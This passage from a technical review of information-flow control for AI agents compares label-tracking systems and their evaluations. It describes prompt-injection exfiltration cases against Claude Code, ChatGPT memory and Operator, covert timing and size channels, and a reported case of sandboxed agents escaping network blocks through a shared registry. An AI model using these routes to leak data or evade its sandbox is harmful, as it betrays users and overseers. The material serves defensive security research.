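The labels are only as reliable as the first and third steps. Zou and colleagues describe reliable segmentation as an open research problem. They acknowledge that an attacker could write text that blurs the boundary between sources, which could give a memory too permissive a label. For example, if the system attributed a detail from the private email to the web page alone, it would mark the detail as public. A single label for the whole session can't fail in this way.

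They accept the risk partly because AgentKernel also limits which files and network addresses each tool may use. These limits would stop a tool from sending a mislabelled memory to an unapproved server, but they would not stop the agent from posting it to a public channel that the tool was allowed to use. That destination would pass the kernel's check even though the memory's label was wrong.

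## How labels accumulate over long tasks and many agents

If one label covers a whole session, the agent can do less after each job, even if every job was harmless. Suppose the agent finishes the contract task, and the user then asks it in the same session to answer a supplier's email and update a public web page. Reading the email makes the session untrusted, so a careful system will stop the agent from changing any settings. The agent also still counts as confidential because of the contract, so it can't update the page, although that job has nothing to do with the contract.

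This follows from the join, because reading more data can never loosen a combined label. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, work out the consequences for a label made of a set of permitted readers, R, and a trust level, t. When the agent reads data labelled (R′, t′), its own label becomes

(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

As an agent reads data, its label's set of permitted readers can only shrink and its trust level can only fall. With |U| possible readers and |T| trust levels, the label can tighten at most |U| + |T| − 1 times. For ten colleagues and two trust levels, the limit is 11, after which nobody may receive anything the agent writes. Kravchenko and colleagues also prove that once a rule about recipients or trust has blocked an action, reading more data cannot unblock it.

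Label creep affects one container, such as a process or a session, and starting again with an empty one fixes it. Taint explosion is harder to fix because the labels have spread to other objects, which keep them after the session ends. For example, many coding agents read an instruction file called AGENTS.md at startup. If an agent with a confidential label adds a line to that file, every later session starts with that label. Shared logs, stored memories and messages between agents can have the same effect.

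### A simulation of labels spreading between agents

Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this last route in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. They call the whole problem label creep, although much of what they measure is the spread of labels from one agent to another.

The simulator represents a task as a dependency graph. Each node is a tool call, and an arrow runs from one call to another that needs its output. Most of the tests used 1,000 random graphs with 20 calls each and about one dependency per call. The simulator divides the calls among several agents and marks some as sensitive. An agent takes on a high label when it makes a sensitive call, or when it receives or passes on text from an agent that already has the label. It never loses the label.

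The measure of loss is

loss = (tool calls that introduce a high label or run under one) / (all tool calls).

Gregory and colleagues also calculate excess loss, the loss beyond that of an ideal network for the same task. The ideal network directly links every pair of agents in which one needs the other's output, and no other pairs.

Suppose four agents share the contract task. Agent A reads the contract, B fetches the web page and runs the test script, C writes the summary and D posts the notice. With direct links from A to C and from B to D, only reading the contract and writing the summary count towards the loss, so the loss is 2/5, or 40%. Now suppose all messages go through an orchestrator, an agent that coordinates the others, and that the contract reaches it first. The orchestrator takes on the high label and passes it to D along with the web page. Posting the notice now counts too,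 so the loss is 60% and the excess loss is 20 percentage points. A single agent that read the contract first would have a loss of 100%.

Gregory and colleagues compared the ideal network with nine others:

- a mesh, in which every agent has a link to every other
- a ring, in which each agent has two neighbours
- a star, in which all messages pass through an orchestrator
- a hierarchy, in which they pass through managers and a supervisor
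- five random networks

With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, excess loss was about 5 percentage points in the star, 4 in the hierarchy and 3 in the ring. The mesh did as well as the ideal network. In a separate test with one sensitive call, excess loss grew as tasks lengthened from 4 calls to 20.

Denser networks, those with a larger share of the possible links, almost always lost less, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between density and loss. Networks with longer average routes between agents tended to lose more, with a correlation of 0.87 when ten calls were sensitive. The simulation ran ten million times for each network, but the correlations compare only nine networks. The direction of the result is more convincing than the exact figure because a direct link keeps the text away from agents that don't need it.

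In the simulation, a link carries only text that some tool call needs, so adding a link never exposes an agent to extra text. Real agents with more links might well send more messages, which would spread labels further, so the simulation results are not a reason to have agents talk to each other more.

Increasing the number of working agents from 5 to 20 also reduced the loss, because each agent's context then held less of the task. But it adds links to monitor, from 10 in a mesh of 5 agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Gregory and colleagues suggest that a sparser random network could do almost as well as a mesh, and mention a design that should have 70% fewer links on average. However, the five-agent network they drew from that design had a density of 0.7, which is only 30% fewer links than a mesh.

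Giving the sensitive calls to a few specialised agents, such as one that handles all the banking, reduced the loss in every network. The loss fell most in the ideal network, so the excess loss in networks with indirect routes rose.

None of these changes removes the loss. If 10 of the 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 50% before any label has spread, and calls that depend on sensitive results add to it. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a safe way to remove labels.

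The simulation uses no language model, has only two labels and allows no declassification. Its tasks are random graphs, which may not resemble real work. The measure also counts some calls that no system would refuse, such as writing the summary to a private file. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing networks, but they don't predict how many tasks a real group of agents would fail to complete.

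### Dropping labels in a new process

Zheng and colleagues write in ActPlane that when a single process has too many labels, "spawning a fresh subprocess clears inherited labels". This appears to contradict their tracking rules, under which a new process inherits its parent's labels and propagation never removes any. Their software documentation also describes rules that follow an agent's descendants "however many hops" away they are. Neither description explains how a new subprocess could clear the labels it inherits.

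One plausible way to reconcile them is that the new process comes from a launcher with no labels, so it inherits none. That would be safe as long as the launcher passes on nothing from the old process, but the new agent would have no information about the earlier work.

Alternatively, the remedy might depend on ActPlane's policy domains. Whoever writes a rule may clear that rule's labels within their own domain and the domains below it, but nobody may clear a protective label inherited from above. An agent could then start a subprocess without the labels from its own rules, but the subprocess would keep a CONTRACT label that an administrator set up in advance. This reading is safer, but the labels that matter most for secrecy would remain.

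If ActPlane simply cleared every label when a process started a child, it would lose real dependencies. On Linux, a new process begins with a copy of its parent's memory, which may include the contract. Switching to another program replaces that memory, but the parent can still pass text on the command line:

```
post-notice "The penalty in clause 7 is ..."
```

The new program receives part of the contract without reading any labelled file, so ActPlane's rule for file reads would not restore the label. Kravchenko and colleagues call starting a child without its parent's label a "laundering path" for data the parent has already read. In APPA, every child starts with its parent's label.

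Zheng and colleagues' rule language has a separate command for removing labels, but their tests don't show how well it works. None of the rules they generated for 607 policies used the command. They explain that it is meant for long sessions in which labels build up, and their collection of policies contains no such sessions.

Trusted Solaris, an older operating system with built-in labels, supported a safer arrangement. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris Developer's Guide* advises programmers to create a child process, change its label and have it do the work that belongs at the other level. As in ActPlane, the child inherits its parent's label; a separate system call changes it. The child should return as little as possible, such as whether a calculation succeeded. If the child handles the sensitive data from the start, the parent never acquires a label that somebody later has to remove.

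### A new label for each prompt

*AgentLoupe* labels each chain of events with a number. To limit the spread of labels, the kernel gives the agent a new number at each independent prompt and records a link to the old one. An older number cannot replace a newer one, and numbers cannot cross between sessions, although the log still shows the connection. Users can also make labels expire after a set time.

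In one test, an agent wrote a malicious instruction into AGENTS.md. A later session read the file and, after an ordinary request from the user, ran the command in it. Each session had its own number, but AgentLoupe could still trace the command through the file to the session that planted it. Without separate numbers, an investigator would have had to pick the attack out of one long chain containing both sessions.

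This works because AgentLoupe only observes. An investigator can follow a link in a log, but a check that blocks actions needs the restriction itself. Suppose the user asks for a summary of the contract and then for a public notice in the same conversation. The second prompt gets a new number, but the model still has the contract in its context. A blocking system that used only the new number would let the agent post a sentence from the contract. Following the links to earlier prompts would prevent this, but it would also bring back the accumulated restrictions. Starting an empty conversation would be safe as long as the agent could not read the contract's contents from a file or memory without their label.

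Letting labels expire has the same weakness, since a confidential contract is still confidential after an hour. *AgentLoupe* also gives no figures for how often its labels spread too far or miss a real connection.

### Branching before the agent reads

APPA lets an agent isolate part of a task before its label changes. If a tool's result would tighten the label, the software holds the call until the agent either accepts the tighter label or moves the call to a child branch. The child receives a copy of the conversation so far, along with its label. Any further restrictions apply only to the child, which can finish in three ways:

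- The agent discards the branch, and the parent's label stays the same.
- The child returns a labelled result, and the parent takes on that label if it accepts the result.
- The child returns an answer in a format that the parent fixed in advance, such as yes or no, a number within a range or a choice from a list. The format can't include free text.

In the contract task, a child could read the contract and report whether the user has to sign it by Friday. The parent could still post the notice because it would never see the contract. But even a yes or no reveals something about the contract, and text planted in a document could make the child give the wrong answer. An administrator therefore has to decide in advance which label the answer gets. Discarding a branch doesn't undo anything the child did outside the conversation, such as sending an email.

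The parent agent has to branch before it reads the contract, because once the contract is in its context, every new child starts out confidential too. An agent often can't predict which tool result will restrict it, so APPA's early warning is valuable.

Zhou and colleagues' ELBA has a similar hierarchy, in which an agent can start sub-agents only under the same policy or a stricter one. An ELBA agent often continues a task by putting what it has learned into another agent's prompt. A long task can therefore become a chain of agents in which each inherits the restrictions on its predecessor's findings, unless the program isolates the sensitive reads.

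Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios. An agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 176 of 200 runs (88%). Completion fell to 56.5% without child branches and to 35.0% without APPA's suggestions for getting past a refused action. No attacks succeeded in any version. This is good evidence that branching can keep a restricted agent working, but because Bench-Corp was built to stress accumulated labels, the results don't show how often ordinary work needs branches.

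Kravchenko and colleagues left out AgentDojo partly because its tasks are short and usually end soon after the agent reads something and acts on it. This limits what we can learn about label creep from most of the earlier test results. ELBA's policies, for instance, reduced the number of completed tasks by at least a third even though each task was short, and the loss could be larger in a day-long session.

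### Planning each request without the old data

Girrens and Wang designed SPA for agents that carry results from one request to the next. The planning model writes a new plan for each request and never receives what the tools return. SPA stores each result with its label. For later requests, the planning model receives only a description of the result: its format, its meaning, why an earlier plan produced it and which request it came from.

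If the user asks on Tuesday for Monday's summary of the contract, the planner can include the stored summary in its plan without reading it. The planner's context therefore collects no restrictions from the contract, however many requests the user makes. The summary's label returns when SPA retrieves the text, so old restrictions continue to apply. If the agent saved an untrusted invoice on Monday and the payment tool requires trusted data, SPA will reject a plan on Tuesday to pay the invoice amount.

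To test this, Girrens and Wang divided each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests. SPA completed 62.5% of the tasks without label checks and 35.3% with them, and the checks rejected about 45% of runs. The checks reduced the number of tasks completed by 44%, compared with 45% when SPA received each task as a single request.

The loss from the checks therefore did not grow when results had to last across several requests. This is encouraging, but five requests is not a long session, and the tasks were worded differently in the two tests. SPA's losses seem to come mostly from labels already on the data when it arrived, rather than labels that built up later.

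Hiding stored data from the planner lowered completion only slightly. With the label checks off, completion was 62.5% when the data was hidden and 65.9% when the planner saw the actual values. With the checks on, later plans retrieved the right earlier result in 89.9% of the cases where SPA had stored one.

### Capture checking moves the restriction to the results

In TACIT, secrets never enter the context of the agent's main model. That context stays clean however many contracts the agent's programs process, so the agent can still post the public notice. TACIT may therefore seem to avoid label creep altogether.

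The restriction instead follows everything that a program computes from the secret. In the main scenario that Odersky and colleagues describe, an agent compares confidential contracts and summarises what has changed. A simplified version might look like this:

```
val both    = oldContract.aggregate(newContract)
val changes = both.map((a, b) => diff(a, b))
val summary = changes.map(summarize)
val penalty = summary.map(s => s.contains("penalty"))
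```

Each line produces another `Classified` value. The agent can save the summary to an approved private file, but it can't use `penalty` to decide whether to contact the legal department. After fifty such steps, the agent's context would still be clean, but the agent could have fifty results it can't use to plan its next action.

This still improves on labeling a whole process, because unrelated work remains unrestricted. The advantage shrinks when most of the agent's inputs are secret or when the software also wraps outside text, as TACIT's AgentDojo version does. A long-running agent would then keep most of what it had learned in wrappers, which is close to taint explosion even though the compiler has tracked every value correctly.

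The wrapper's type also doesn't record which secrets went into a result. A text based on the contract has the type `Classified[Text]`, and so does one based on both the contract and a medical record. Denning's labels would distinguish the two by listing both categories on the second text. In a long TACIT session, a person deciding whether to release a result would have to trace the earlier code to find out whose secrets the result contains.

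## Which leaks each layer fails to see

As labels accumulate, they block harmless actions. The opposite failure is a leak the system misses because the data has moved somewhere untracked. Garby and colleagues point out that a guarantee about data flows holds only where those flows are tracked, and that tracking is rarely complete.

In step 3 of the example task, the agent runs a project's test script. Suppose an attacker has altered the script so that it opens the contract and sends it to an outside server.

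### Programs that start other programs

TACIT's compiler can prove that the agent's code has permission to start the test command and passes it no secret text, but it can't prove anything about the script. The script may be in another language, and it has whatever file and network access the operating system gives it. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that once a snippet starts an outside program, the guarantee is only as strong as the list of permitted commands.

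Secret text can also lose its protection when a command returns it. TACIT's library returns a command's output as an ordinary `String`, whatever the command has read. If a permitted program can open the contract, the contract's text reaches the agent without the `Classified` wrapper that reading the file through the library would have added. The library's strict mode blocks common file commands, but the published interface leaves it off by default.

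Odersky and colleagues recommend permitting only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. One of their examples of a safe command is sbt, a build tool for Scala projects. This seems a poor choice because sbt runs code from the project it builds, including any code the agent has just edited. A sandbox would help if the tests can run without access to either the contract or the network. If they need both, the user must again grant two permissions that are each reasonable but together allow a leak.

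### What system calls leave out

A kernel check can stop the altered script if somebody has labelled the contract. But system calls carry little information about what text means, so the kernel can detect that a process is writing to a file but not whether the text is a summary or a threat. Rules that match a program's name have a similar weakness. Zheng and colleagues note that a rule against running Git does not apply to a different program that does the same job, although the kernel still detects that program's file writes and connections.

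The kernel also cannot track data inside a remote service. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a case that OpenAI reported in 2026. During internal training and evaluation, with some safeguards disabled, agents in separate sandboxes shared a software package registry. They used it to communicate and to make internet requests that their sandboxes would have blocked. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. Blocking direct connections could not prevent this, because the registry made the connections for them. Labels would have helped only if the registry had kept them and applied the same rules.

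Zheng and colleagues' safety test gives some idea of how much these gaps matter. It used the 361 tasks in OpenAgentSafety, a set of workplace and personal-assistant jobs that involve harmful actions such as leaking passwords or altering financial records. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of those (74%) before the harm was complete, and the other 28 went ahead.

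The 28 misses were of three kinds:

- harmful messages in a chat, which leave no trace that the kernel can check
- harmful text in a file that the agent was allowed to write
- changes inside a service, such as an upload or a database edit

In the service cases, ActPlane had a rule for the right destination, but the agent reached it by a route that ActPlane does not monitor. Covering such routes would require checks specific to each service's protocol.

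ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it, so some of its success came from blocking too much. The agent that wrote the rules had an advantage because the request often named the file, command or account involved. Instructions hidden in a web page would not appear in the request, so this test provides weaker evidence about prompt injection than about harmful requests.

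### Indirect paths past the tool boundary

A check at the tool boundary decides whether the test script may run, but it does not review what the script then does. This can go wrong even without an attacker. An agent may write a script early in a session, forget that it also commits code, and run it before the tests have passed.

Zheng and colleagues built a test around such indirect paths. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 software projects, and an AI agent wrote five traces for each rule. A trace is a realistic record of coding work, including the user's prompts and the agent's commands. Two traces obeyed the rule, one by coming close to the limit and the other by doing something that only resembled a violation. The other three broke it:

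- directly, through a tool call
- through a script that the agent had written earlier
- inside another file that looked harmless to run

The researchers replayed all 190 traces under five systems and let the agent take up to five more steps. A language model then judged each outcome. A system succeeded on a violation if it intervened and the agent began to correct itself, and on compliant work if it did not intervene.

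| System | Successful outcomes | Violations handled (of 114) | Compliant traces left alone (of 76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model that reviews each tool call | 48.4% | 44 | 48 |
| Pattern matching on tool calls | 45.3% | 38 | 48 |
| FIDES | 48.9% | 41 | 52 |
| ActPlane without explanations | 53.7% | 27 | 75 |
| ActPlane | 75.8% | 86 | 58 |

All five systems performed similarly on direct violations. When violations were hidden inside another file, the three tool-call checks detected almost none, while ActPlane still detected many. This is good evidence for checks in the kernel, because the systems differed where we would expect from their designs. ActPlane's score was also stable, at 77.4%, when the test was repeated with a different model.

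### Detection and explanation

The headline scores combine the effect of the layer with the effect of ActPlane's explanations. The kernel engine detected 75.4% of violations without explanations and 77.2% with them, compared with 34% to 40% for the tool-call checks. So checking in the kernel rather than at tool calls roughly doubled detection, and the explanations added little.

Explanations had a much larger effect on what the agent did next. It moved towards compliance in 97.7% of detected violations when the refusal came with an explanation, but in only 31.4% when it did not, which is why the same engine scored only 53.7% without explanations.

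For secrecy, this way of scoring is partly misleading. If the kernel blocks a leak, the contract is safe whether or not the agent understands why. But detecting a leak doesn't always mean blocking it. In the 607 rules from which the 38 came, 66% of the clauses only notify the agent and let the action proceed. The detection rates therefore measure how much each layer can observe, not how many leaks it would have stopped.

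Most of these rules are unrelated to secrets. In the larger collection, 60% of clauses concern running programs and 37% concern writing files, while fewer than 1% concern the network. A typical rule requires the agent to run tests before committing code. FIDES was not designed to track the order of such events, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it protects a contract.

Zheng and colleagues also built the test themselves, to include the indirect paths that earlier tests had left out. To make the comparison fairer, they had a separate agent write the rules for ActPlane, FIDES and the pattern matcher without access to the traces.

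Many of ActPlane's misses came from the rules, not the kernel. When the researchers showed the rule-writing agent the evidence from each miss and let it revise the rule once, detection rose from 77.2% to 94.7%. The improvement would probably be smaller on new traces, since the revised rules were tested on the same traces the agent had learned from.

Helpful explanations also carry a small risk. Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that an agent can learn from a refusal that a protected file exists, then pass that fact on in a message that contains no labelled data.

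### TACIT's leak tests

Odersky and colleagues ran a narrower test, which checked whether secret text appeared in the agent's output. Their sample software project had a secret directory containing a database, classified documents and API keys, which give programs access to online services. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, some of which posed as system messages or claimed that the secrets were only test data. Another 11 trials had no injection and instead used a malicious request from the user. In five of these the user asked for the secrets directly, and in six the user pretended to have authority, for example as an administrator dealing with an emergency.

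Each model had 131 trials. The researchers ran every trial once with the secrets in `Classified` wrappers and once with them as plain text.

| Model | No leak, classified | No leak, plain text | Leaks from 120 injections, plain text | Leaks from 11 malicious requests, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.5% | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 91.6% | 3 | 8 |

No secret reached the output in any of the 262 trials with wrappers. The wrappers also didn't lower the agents' completion rates on ordinary tasks. Sonnet completed 99.2% with wrappers and 83.3% without, and MiniMax completed 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's gap was an artifact of the setup, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

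Most of the improvement in secrecy came from the malicious requests, which accounted for 10 of the 13 leaks. The two models had already resisted 237 of the 240 injections without the compiler, so wrappers could have prevented at most three leaks in those trials. Eleven malicious requests are too few to estimate how often a model would comply with one.

In the malicious trials, the wrapper kept the secrets from the model and its provider but not necessarily from the person asking for them, because TACIT can show wrapped text in the user's terminal.

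The researchers designed this suite to measure the property that TACIT is meant to provide. It shows that the wrapper works when an administrator has marked the right directory and the agent uses only TACIT's tools. The attacks they describe don't include reading the secrets through an outside program, and this omission is the gap most likely to matter for a coding agent.

They also adapted TACIT to AgentDojo's four standard domains (banking, office work, Slack and travel) without changing the tasks or attacks. Of 963 attacks on each of two models, only one succeeded. A user had asked the agent to book a hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for a different hotel in that hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, and AgentDojo counted the mention of the other hotel as a successful attack.

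Odersky and colleagues blame the scoring, since their policy lets public reviews reach the user. Their objection is fair, but the attacker still got an advertisement in front of the user, and a system that tracks only secrecy is not designed to prevent that.

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that fixes its plan in advance, also let through one attack with the same two models, so the results don't show that either system is more secure. The systems differ more in usefulness. With o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer tasks than CaMeL in all four domains, by 3 to 29 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT did better in two domains and worse in two. Odersky and colleagues call the results comparable, which seems to understate TACIT's shortfall with o4-mini.

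### Why the scores cannot rank the layers

TACIT's 100% and ActPlane's 75.8% measure different things, so they don't show that TACIT works better. ActPlane's score is the share of cases with the right outcome, including cases where the work was compliant and the system should not have interfered. It also depends on how well an agent translated loosely worded English into rules. TACIT's score measures only whether known secrets stayed out of the output, after someone had marked where they were.

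Each system's own test also avoids that system's main weakness. TACIT would probably miss many of the hidden violations in Zheng and colleagues' test, because they happen inside a program that the agent's code starts. ActPlane would struggle with TACIT's test, in which a secret can leak by reaching the hosted model. The agent needs its connection to that model to work, and the kernel can't distinguish the secret from the rest of the traffic on it.

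The same caution applies to ELBA, which resisted every injection in its worst-case test. The tools in that test send messages and fetch pages but don't run scripts, so attacks had no indirect path.

### Signals in timing and size

A system can track every word of the contract and still leak information about it. *AgenticOS* (2026), which proposes an operating system for agents, lists four ways in which an agent could signal a secret through permitted actions:

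- the time between its requests
- the length of its outputs
- whether it makes a certain request at all
- which of several acceptable wordings it chooses

An agent could leak whether a contract contains a penalty clause by writing a longer notice when it does. A label on the whole process prevents this by blocking every notice. TACIT's wrapper prevents it by keeping the answer about the clause away from the code that writes the notice.

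Timing is harder to control, and none of the three layers controls it. In TACIT, a function inside `map` could take longer when the contract contains a penalty clause, which would delay any notice the program posts afterwards. Odersky and colleagues acknowledge this kind of leak. With labels on processes, a process that has read the contract could keep the processor busy, and another process on the same machine could measure its own slowdown. A system that labels values at the tool boundary labels a result's content, but not when it arrives.

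*Time Protection* (2018) traces this problem to a 1973 paper by Butler Lampson on confining programs. It argues that operating systems should isolate programs in time as well as in memory, and presents a design for seL4, a small kernel with unusually thorough proofs. Researchers had already proved that seL4 has no storage channels, which would let programs signal through shared data. But according to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), nobody had yet produced an equivalent proof for timing. That paper describes time protection mathematically so that a proof could build on the earlier ones.

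In *Plugging Side-Channel Leaks with Timing Information Flow Control*, Ford suggests extending labels to cover time. Each file, message or process would have one label for its contents and another for information revealed by the timing of events, such as a process ending or a message arriving. This fits with Denning's approach, but none of the agent systems compared here uses such labels.

*AgenticOS* proposes more practical limits. The system can send requests only in fixed time windows, pad outputs to a standard size, require fixed templates for sensitive work, and cap the number of requests. These measures slow a leak without stopping it, and they also slow the agent. Slowing these leaks is a low priority for most users, because an attacker who can get a whole file out through an unmonitored script has little reason to signal it one bit at a time.

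Some leaks of this kind, however, don't need the agent's cooperation. *Whisper Leak* (2025) shows that someone observing the encrypted traffic between a user and a hosted model can infer a prompt's topic from packet sizes and timing. The agent has to send data to its model, so no label forbids this traffic. TACIT's trusted local model reduces the exposure because the contract's text never crosses the network.

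### Claude Code and the exempt commands

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven real attacks on agents and classes all of them as failures of secure information flow. It uses the term broadly, to include cases where an agent followed instructions from an unknown source. Whether a particular layer would have stopped an attack depends heavily on its configuration.

In 2025, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asked the user before running a shell command, but it exempted some that its developers had judged harmless. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, a security researcher's account of an attack on the agent, explains that some of the exempt commands look up internet addresses. Instructions hidden in a source file got the agent to put secret keys from the project into such an address, and the lookup sent the keys to an outside server. NIST's *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*,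 the US government's record of the flaw, attributes it to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands".

A check that labels tool results could easily have missed this attack, because a shell command can read a file and send its contents in one step, leaving no intermediate result to label. FIDES's trust rule would have stopped it, since the source file made the model's context untrusted, but only if the administrator had required a trusted context for every shell command. That requirement would also prevent an agent from running a project's tests after reading a stranger's code.

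To stop the leak, a kernel label on the key file would have had to follow the keys from the program that read them to the program that made the lookup, even if the text never passed through a file. The rule would also have had to cover address lookups, not just ordinary connections. Many Linux machines hand lookups to a local service, so a rule that blocked only outside addresses would have missed the leak.

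If the key file had been on its list of secret paths, TACIT would have returned the keys in a wrapper. The agent's code could not then have put the keys into a command, because a command's arguments must be plain text. This protection works only if the administrator disables Claude Code's own shell tool and leaves shells off the list of permitted commands.

Embrace The Red suggested a much simpler fix, removing four commands from the exempt list. Anthropic fixed the flaw within two weeks of the report. Ordinary access control was enough to block this route, but it would not have covered other harmless-looking commands that could send data.

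### ChatGPT's memories and the invisible image

In another attack, a document or website planted an instruction in the long-term memory of the ChatGPT Mac app. In every later conversation, the instruction made the app load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's words in the image's URL.

Labels on values offered the best chance of stopping this. If the memory had been stored with the untrusted label of the page it came from, the software could have refused to treat it as the user's own preference, even in a new session.

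Stopping the leak itself would have been harder for a check on tool calls, because the app usually loads images as part of displaying the model's answer, not through a tool call. A policy would have had to cover displayed text as a possible way for data to leave, and require a check of any address in it before the app loaded anything.

A kernel label would have been too coarse to stop the leak, because the app holds all the user's conversations and needs the network for all of them. A rule that allowed connections only to OpenAI's servers could have worked, but it would also have blocked legitimate images from elsewhere. Capture checking would have missed the leak, because the leak did not happen in code that the agent wrote.

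### ChatGPT Operator and the page that copied text

ChatGPT Operator was an agent that used a web browser on the user's behalf. In one attack, a user asked it to look into a GitHub issue, where planted text led it to the attacker's page. That page contained instructions to open a settings page on another website, where the user was already logged in, and copy the user's personal details into a text box on the attacker's page.

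At the kernel level, this is one browser with encrypted connections to several websites. If the browser were labeled confidential whenever it opened a private page, it could no longer visit other sites. The user could instead have run the GitHub task in a separate browser process with no other logins. This is the crude split into compartments again, but it would have stopped the attack, because the task did not need the user's personal details.

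TACIT would have needed an interface that returned private pages in wrappers. An agent that operates a browser by looking at the screen has to read the page to know where to click, so wrapping the page would prevent the agent from doing most of its work.

A run-time check could have labelled text by the website it came from and refused to enter details from one site into another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers such controls better than asking the user to approve every page, but says that building them for AI models is still an open problem. The check would also have to cover each keystroke, because the attacker's page captured the details as soon as the agent entered them. Asking the user to confirm before the agent submitted a form would have been too late.

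## Who may remove a label

Every usable system needs a way to remove labels, because an agent that only accumulates them can share its work with fewer and fewer people. Isolating the sensitive steps, as LIO's `toLabeled` does, keeps the rest of a program usable, but the result still has its label. In *Declassification*, Sabelfeld and Sands give everyday examples of programs that have to reveal something secret. A payroll system may publish the average salary, which depends on every individual salary. A login program that rejects a wrong password reveals that the real password is something else.

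Once a system allows such exceptions, its guarantee depends on the declassifier. Suppose a declassifier should post only a contract's signing date, but a bug makes it post the whole text. The contract is then public even if the kernel, compiler or interpreter enforced every other rule correctly.

### Four dimensions of a release

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release policies by what information a program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A policy for the signing date might be:

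- What: the date, but no other part of the contract.
- Who: the user, or a program acting for the user.
- Where: one function or one trusted process.
- When: only after both parties have signed.

A policy that covers only one dimension can fail. For example, a policy may allow a shop to log up to four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase. This limits what the shop releases, but an attacker who can choose which digits are logged can learn all sixteen in four purchases.

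The "what" dimension has a fairly simple mathematical definition. Let d(x) be the signing date of contract x, and let out(x) be everything an outsider sees when the agent works with that contract. The agent releases no more than the date if, for any two contracts x and y,

d(x) = d(y) implies out(x) = out(y).

Two contracts with the same date but different penalties must therefore produce the same notice. Sabelfeld and Myers call a version of this rule delimited release.

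The rule can let an agent publish a whole contract even when the policy allows it to publish only a hash, a short code computed from the text and used to check whether two copies match. With that policy, the rule compares only contracts that have the same hash, so if no two contracts share one, a program that posts the full text also satisfies the rule. Sabelfeld and Sands point out this problem for hashed passwords and encrypted secrets. Recovering a text from its hash is normally very hard, but the rule doesn't account for that difficulty.

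### Stopping an attacker from steering the release

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, deal with the danger that an attacker takes control of a legitimate release. Declassification is robust if an attacker can affect neither what the program releases nor whether it releases anything. One of their examples, adapted to the contract, looks like this:

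```
if announce:
    post("public-channel", declassify(date))
```

An attacker who can change `announce` decides whether the program releases the date, and one who can copy the penalty clause into `date` can make the program post the clause instead. The release is robust only if the attacker cannot change either variable.

When a program is robust, an attacker who interferes with it learns no more than one who only watches. A reviewer therefore only has to check what the program releases when nobody attacks it. Robustness is a stronger requirement than a rule about who may call `declassify`. Such a rule can stop an agent from declassifying the contract directly, but not from persuading another program to do so. A robust program can still make an inappropriate release, since a program that always posts the whole contract is robust.

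Strict robustness would rule out many ordinary tasks. If a supplier emails to ask when the parties signed the contract, that message affects whether the agent reveals the date. Myers and colleagues define a weaker property, qualified robustness, which lets a program endorse particular untrusted data and then use it in deciding what to release. Endorsing a stranger's text can thus weaken secrecy as well as integrity.

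### Small trusted programs in HiStar and Flume

HiStar's virus scanner shows how small a declassifier can be. Zeldovich and colleagues adapted ClamAV, an open-source scanner with more than 40,000 lines of code and a history of security flaws, and wrote `wrap`, a 110-line program that starts it. The scanner can read the user's files but can't send anything to the network. `wrap` owns the user's secrecy category, so it can take the scanner's report and show it on the user's terminal. Apart from the kernel, a reviewer needs to examine only `wrap` to check whether the scanner can leak the files. Owning one category gives no rights over any other, so a bug in `wrap` could not release another user's files.

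`wrap` can be this short because it doesn't have to check the report's contents. The report goes to the owner of the files, so it would reveal nothing new to them even if a hijacked scanner copied the files into it. `wrap` would have a harder job if a company wanted the results on a central server that shouldn't receive the files. A program that passed on only "clean" or "infected" would still release one bit per file, so a hijacked scanner could use 80,000 files to send any 10,000 bytes.

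*Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with a later version of the HiStar paper, says that a small wrapper worked well for narrow jobs such as virus scanning, but that nobody had tried HiStar on general-purpose computing. Most agents are closer to general-purpose computing than to virus scanning.

Krohn and colleagues tested Flume on a larger program, MoinMoin, which runs wikis (websites whose users can edit the pages). Each page can have its own list of permitted readers and writers. MoinMoin's 91,000 lines of Python checked read permissions in 41 places and write permissions in 19, and public records listed at least five recent flaws that let people bypass these checks. Krohn and colleagues moved the decisions about who could read or write a page into `wikilaunch`, a new program of about 1,000 lines, and changed about 1,000 lines of MoinMoin.

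A request to read a page goes through these steps:

1. The web server gives `wikilaunch` the user's name and login token.
2. `wikilaunch` exchanges the token for the user's capabilities.
3. It starts the wiki software with the secrecy tags of that user and the user's groups.
4. The wiki software produces the page, and `wikilaunch` sends it to the user's browser.

`wikilaunch` has to choose the right tags and send the page to the right person, and a small companion program has to check passwords correctly. Neither program needs to interpret the page. If a bug makes the wiki software read somebody else's private page, the software must also take on that person's tag, which `wikilaunch` is not allowed to remove.

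The version that Krohn and colleagues adapted contained three of the five known flaws, one of them in a feature they had switched off. They confirmed that Flume stopped the other two from revealing private pages, even though the faulty code was still there. They also found a new flaw in the original software. A user called Bob could find out whether a secret page named ReasonsToFireBob existed by trying to create a page with that name.

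This is strong evidence for small declassifiers, but the adapted wiki had fewer features than the original. Krohn and colleagues ran out of time to adapt its indexing, hit counters and support for several languages. Flume blocked these features because they pass information through shared files, and restoring them would have required specialised declassifiers. An agent that searches a whole team's documents would have much the same problem.

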